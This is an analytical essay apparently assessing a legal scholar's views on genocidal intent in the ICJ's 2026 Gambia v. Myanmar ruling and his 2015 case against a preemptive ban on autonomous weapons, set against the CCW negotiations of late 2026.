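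On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. It was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide (AFP, *Five key points from historic ICJ Rohingya genocide ruling*, 2026). The judges found that security forces had killed thousands of Rohingya civilians (AFP, *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court*, 2026) and that soldiers had raped Rohingya, committed violence against children and destroyed villages. They concluded that the only reasonable inference was an intention to destroy a substantial part of the group.

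The vote on genocide was nine to six. Each side had appointed one judge for the case, and both voted for the side that appointed them, so the permanent judges split eight to five. Larger majorities held that Myanmar had failed to punish the crimes and ordered it to investigate and prosecute suspects. The judges also voted ten to five to order Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to compensate victims. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

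The result matches what Newton had argued, but that alone does not show that the judges relied on him, since The Gambia's lawyers had made the same case with much more evidence. The discussion of evidence in the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has two paragraphs on oral witness testimony and twelve on the reports of the UN fact-finding mission, which suggests that most of the proof came from those reports. If the judges used Newton's opinion, they most likely did so in the seven paragraphs on "other evidence" or the 25 in which they considered whether anything else could explain Myanmar's conduct.

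The judges inferred intent from factors that do resemble Newton's. They considered the selective targeting of Rohingya, the systematic nature and scale of the violence, and the sexual violence and attacks on children, which they treated as striking at the foundations of the group. But international tribunals have inferred genocidal intent from similar factors since the 1990s, so Newton and the judges could easily have drawn on the same earlier cases.

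Newton's distinction between ethnic cleansing and genocide is now the most disputed part of the ruling. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the court's approach makes it hard to tell ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide apart, and will not necessarily strengthen the convention. *The ICJ's Myanmar finding shifts the dial* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, describes a smaller change in how judges establish intent.

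Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the attackers' only intention. An army can want to drive a people out and also want to destroy those it catches. By his account, the judges agreed on that principle but split over which inferences the evidence allowed. On that reading, the court was not divided over Newton's general point that expulsion and genocide can occur together. The six dissenters were not persuaded that the soldiers' actions in Rakhine showed that Myanmar had genocidal intent.

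## What did Newton argue about autonomous weapons, and how does it draw on the earlier career?

Newton took up the law of new weapons long before he testified in The Hague. He spoke on drones in 2010, and in 2015 he published an essay opposing a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, a treaty that would prohibit them before they came into general use. The essay draws on his time as a negotiator, though some of that experience supports the case for a ban.

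### The 2010 keynote on drones

The University of Denver Sturm College of Law's *Agenda for the 42nd Annual Sutton Colloquium* (2010) lists Newton for 30 minutes on an afternoon panel whose topics included fully autonomous drones, manufacturers' liability and the responsibility of commanders. The drones that had made the subject urgent were not autonomous, since crews flew them by remote control, often from another continent, and a person decided when to fire.

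*Flying into the future*, Newton's published keynote, describes a clash between human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Under human rights law, police may normally kill only to stop a threat to life, while the law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack an enemy fighter who is asleep. A drone strike on a militant at home can therefore be lawful under one and unlawful under the other. Newton denied that the law of armed conflict had become a branch of human rights law. He said it had grown out of military practice, and that its central principle was that a commander's orders limit violence, an idea that very different cultures had reached independently. He also reminded his audience that the leaders who authorized drone strikes would face a system of criminal accountability that had barely existed fifteen years earlier.

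A remotely piloted drone fits the principle of command well, because the crew takes orders and can hold fire if a child walks into view. With an autonomous weapon, the commander gives the order before the weapon has found its target, and nobody reconsiders the order if a child appears. The earlier keynote shares the 2015 essay's outlook more than its argument. In the essay, Newton cites the keynote for the point that adversaries increasingly shelter among civilians.

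### The case against a preemptive ban

Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) traces the legal debate to a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012 against "killer robots". In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, urged states to stop testing and making such weapons until they had agreed on rules. Governments discussed the weapons in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Newton's essay, *Back to the Future*, appeared in 2015 in the international law journal of Case Western Reserve University, where his co-author Scharf taught. Newton thanked Scharf, among others, for contributing to the essay.

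Newton's main argument is that states have usually changed the law of armed conflict after seeing what a new weapon does, and have seldom banned a whole class of weapons in advance. In the twelfth century a church council condemned the crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight, but the ban lapsed once firearms arrived. After air forces bombed entire cities in the Second World War, states agreed in 1977 that an attacker may not treat a city as a single target. The attacker must identify the military objectives in it and apply distinction and proportionality to each.

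The law did adapt to bombing, but only after more than thirty years and a great many civilian deaths. Advocates of a ban want to act early for that reason. They also have a precedent within the CCW, whose members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. Newton could reply that a blinding laser is one device with one cruel effect, whereas engineers can build autonomy into a missile, a mine or a drone, with very different consequences for civilians. That is a good argument against a broad ban, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one.

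Newton also argues that some states and armed groups would ignore a ban and gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. He gives the example of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, writing that landmine use had declined only minimally and that homemade bombs, which do the same job, had spread. But his footnote cites a notice from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines reporting that landmine deaths had fallen to their lowest level since counting began in 1999. He adds in the footnote that 56 states still had active mines, but that figure may reflect how long mines last in the ground more than how many armies were laying them.

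Deaths and use are different measures, since clearing old minefields saves lives even if armies keep laying new mines. But the treaty was meant to prevent deaths, so Newton's evidence makes the ban look more successful than he suggests. The spread of homemade bombs supports his argument better, because insurgents never signed the treaty and could make their own substitute.

Newton is less convincing on the campaigners' motives. He notes that some of them had worked on the landmine treaty and that their new effort at times looked like a way to punish the United States for its drone strikes, but neither point affects whether a ban would protect civilians.

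### The Martens Clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the Martens Clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed it in 1899 as a compromise when governments at The Hague could not agree on how to treat civilians who resisted an occupying army. In its modern form, where no treaty rule applies, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW's preamble repeats this language. At the 2014 meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the most fundamental question was perhaps whether autonomous weapons were compatible with those principles. These opponents argue that if public conscience rejects machines that choose whom to kill, the law may already restrict them.

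Newton had dismissed the clause in 2010 as "aspirational phraseology". In the essay he argues that it can't be the legal basis for a ban, because nothing in diplomatic history or state practice since 1899 supports using it that way. This is persuasive as an account of existing law, since the clause names no weapon and people disagree about what public conscience demands. But campaigners who want a new treaty can still cite the clause as a reason to write one, even if it prohibits nothing by itself.

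Newton also quotes a 1963 judgment in which a Tokyo court condemned the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The court reasoned that a new weapon can be illegal without an express prohibition if its use violates the principles behind existing rules. Newton takes the case as proof that the law already covers new weapons. But the judgment also helps campaigners, because its reasoning is close to the argument he rejects when they base it on the Martens Clause.

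### What Newton hoped the weapons could do

Newton's case for autonomous weapons assumes that engineers can overcome the technical barriers. An autonomous weapon might then improve distinction between combatants and civilians by tracing gunfire to its source and hitting only the people responsible. It might strike a terrorist hiding behind human shields without harming the shields. It would have no passions or prejudices, and it could pass information instantly between units whose soldiers do not share a language.

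He also hoped autonomous weapons would deter individual members of armed groups, who often operate where no court can reach them. His example is Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. A weapon that could recognize Kony's face and check his DNA might search the jungle until it found him, and cancel the attack if an eye scan showed it had the wrong man.

This is the least convincing of his hopes, although it is a fairly modest use of autonomy, since a person has already chosen the target. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters whether or not they have committed crimes. If the weapon is used against law-abiding rebel commanders as readily as against those who massacre villagers, a commander gains no safety by obeying the law. The weapon would deter crimes only if the government spared fighters who obeyed the law, and few governments at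 war would promise that. Kony is also an odd target for a former war crimes official to choose, because the ICC has wanted him since 2005 and his death would rule out a trial. Newton does allow that the weapon might immobilize its target instead of killing him.

Newton's argument about urban warfare is stronger. Bombs do too much damage in a crowded city, and street fighting endangers even more civilians. He imagines weapons that soldiers activate only at chosen times and places, to strike insurgents and spare everyone else.

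*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives a worked example, which Newton does not. An army wants to attack a headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone, which recognizes uniforms well but weapons less well, would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the army must use the drone, since the law requires attackers to choose the feasible means that harms civilians least.

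The example is a strong objection to a total ban, but it depends on the commander knowing how often the drone makes mistakes. That estimate could be badly wrong, because a real city is full of objects and behaviour that nobody tested the drone on, while armies know well what a bomb does to a building. Many people will also see a difference between a cleaner who dies in an explosion and one whom the drone picks out and shoots. The article replies that only people can attack, and that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases, but this answers the objection only for readers who think the commander's aim is what counts.

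### The negotiator's experience in the essay

Newton draws most clearly on his earlier career when he discusses human judgement. The law of armed conflict often requires what is "feasible" or "practicable", and he stresses that the test is what a reasonable war-fighter would have thought at the time. He cites the dispute over "imperative military necessity" as evidence that states meant to preserve commanders' discretion. In that dispute, he had opposed wording that he thought would expose commanders to punishment for good-faith decisions. He argued similarly for deference to commanders in his 2018 article on proportionality.

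This shows continuity in his thinking, but he never says that his work as an Army lawyer or negotiator led him to oppose a ban. His citation of *Proportionality in International Law* is even weaker evidence, because he cites the book only for a quotation, not for its analysis of proportionality. The quotation is from Ian Hamilton, a British general who observed the Russo-Japanese War and warned that armies soon tidy up their accounts of a battle.

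The dispute over necessity also makes his argument harder to make. Newton had defended flexible standards on the understanding that trained people would apply them in good faith, and a machine has no good faith for a court to examine. He admits that such fine-grained reasoning by a computer seems "almost unimaginable", but answers that nobody in 1977 would have anticipated the internet or smartphones either. Although people can be wrong about what technology will never do, his examples don't show that computers will gain this ability, or how an army would know that a particular weapon had it.

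Technology has since made his optimism look more reasonable. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can already recognize uniforms and signs of surrender like raised hands, and a weapon that attacks only tanks or radars needs less judgement than critics suppose. Members of armed groups are harder to identify, because a lookout, or someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone, may be a lawful target but look like any other civilian. The article suggests that a cautious program would hold fire unless it had conclusive evidence. That would protect bystanders, but it would also spare many real fighters in the wars where Newton had the highest hopes for these weapons.

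### The strongest case for a ban, and the best reply

Some advocates of a ban think killing by machine is wrong however accurate the machine is. In the 2023 article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller quotes Heyns's view that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to kill. That view is unlikely to persuade people who don't share the intuition.

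The practical arguments are harder for Newton to answer, because he too wants the law to protect civilians. The law relies on judgements that he could barely imagine a computer making. Governments may go to war more readily if they can risk machines instead of soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot the wrong person at one checkpoint, but a fault in a program can affect every weapon that runs it. The instant sharing of information that Newton counts as a benefit could spread errors just as quickly. Armies that come to depend on such weapons will be reluctant to give them up, so waiting for more evidence is also risky.

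Newton acknowledges that nobody can prosecute a machine for its mistakes and that its programmers may be too remote to blame. His only reply is that autonomous weapons might make compliance more consistent. Fewer violations would be welcome, but someone should still answer for those that remain.

Heller, a professor in Copenhagen who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, gives a better answer. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules set by people, so those people have made the decision to kill. He thinks critics greatly overstate the gap in accountability. His argument works well against a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot tell farmers from fighters, but less well against one who honestly relied on misleading test results. Under the standard that Newton has long defended, a court would probably acquit the second commander. It would probably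 also acquit a soldier who made an honest mistake, so the gap is not new, but it could grow as armies hand more decisions to machines.

Heller's best point is that critics measure machines against an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, while decades of psychological research show that people in danger are biased, exhausted and often angry. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers do. He concedes that the most persuasive objection is that these weapons would make it easier to go to war, but adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

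This defence is stronger than Newton's because it starts from evidence about how people behave in combat, though it still depends on a forecast about machines. It also creates a problem for Newton, because if soldiers judge as badly as Heller says, courts have less reason to defer to them.

### The debate in late 2026

Newton's essay records his view in 2015, and he may have revised it. The weapons have advanced since then. Navies had long used automatic guns against incoming missiles, but by 2023 armies had attacked with weapons that had a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, according to Heller. Russia and Ukraine both had drones that could attack autonomously, though people normally supervised them, and it was unclear whether either side had let them attack on their own. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more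 talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have had limited use in conflict zones but have not been widely deployed.

A ban would therefore now come after the first use of autonomous weapons but before their general use. That weakens Newton's argument for waiting, because he expected legal debate to follow once people knew what the weapons could do, and they now know a good deal more than they did in 2015.

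Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on binding rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on one at a CCW conference in Geneva that November. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

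In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and blames both governments. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 3.30 on the last morning, 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News.

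Newton had predicted that negotiating any ban would take a long time and produce a poor text. He was right about the time, but the talks stalled because a few powerful states could veto them. The delay does not show that states would break a treaty they had joined.

Løvold thinks governments serious about rules must now look outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Newton's worry about compliance would matter more for a treaty made that way, because Russia and the United States, both leading developers of these weapons, would probably stay out. The landmine treaty is only a partial guide to what such an agreement could achieve, because clearing old mines saves lives whoever laid them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have no equivalent.

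Legal scholars draw opposite conclusions from the law's weaknesses. *Killer Instinct Lethal Autonomous Weapons in the Modern Battle Landscape*, in the *Texas Law Review*, argues for a new treaty based on disarmament, because existing treaties focus on human actors and states have often failed to comply with them. Disarmament limits what states may build or own, which is usually easier to check than a decision in battle. That advantage may be small for autonomous weapons, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

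*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* supports Newton's position, arguing that distinction restricts how armies use weapons and cannot justify a blanket ban on current or near-future autonomous ones. This is a good answer to the claim that such weapons are already illegal, but a weaker objection to a new treaty, because states can agree to give up weapons that existing law allows.
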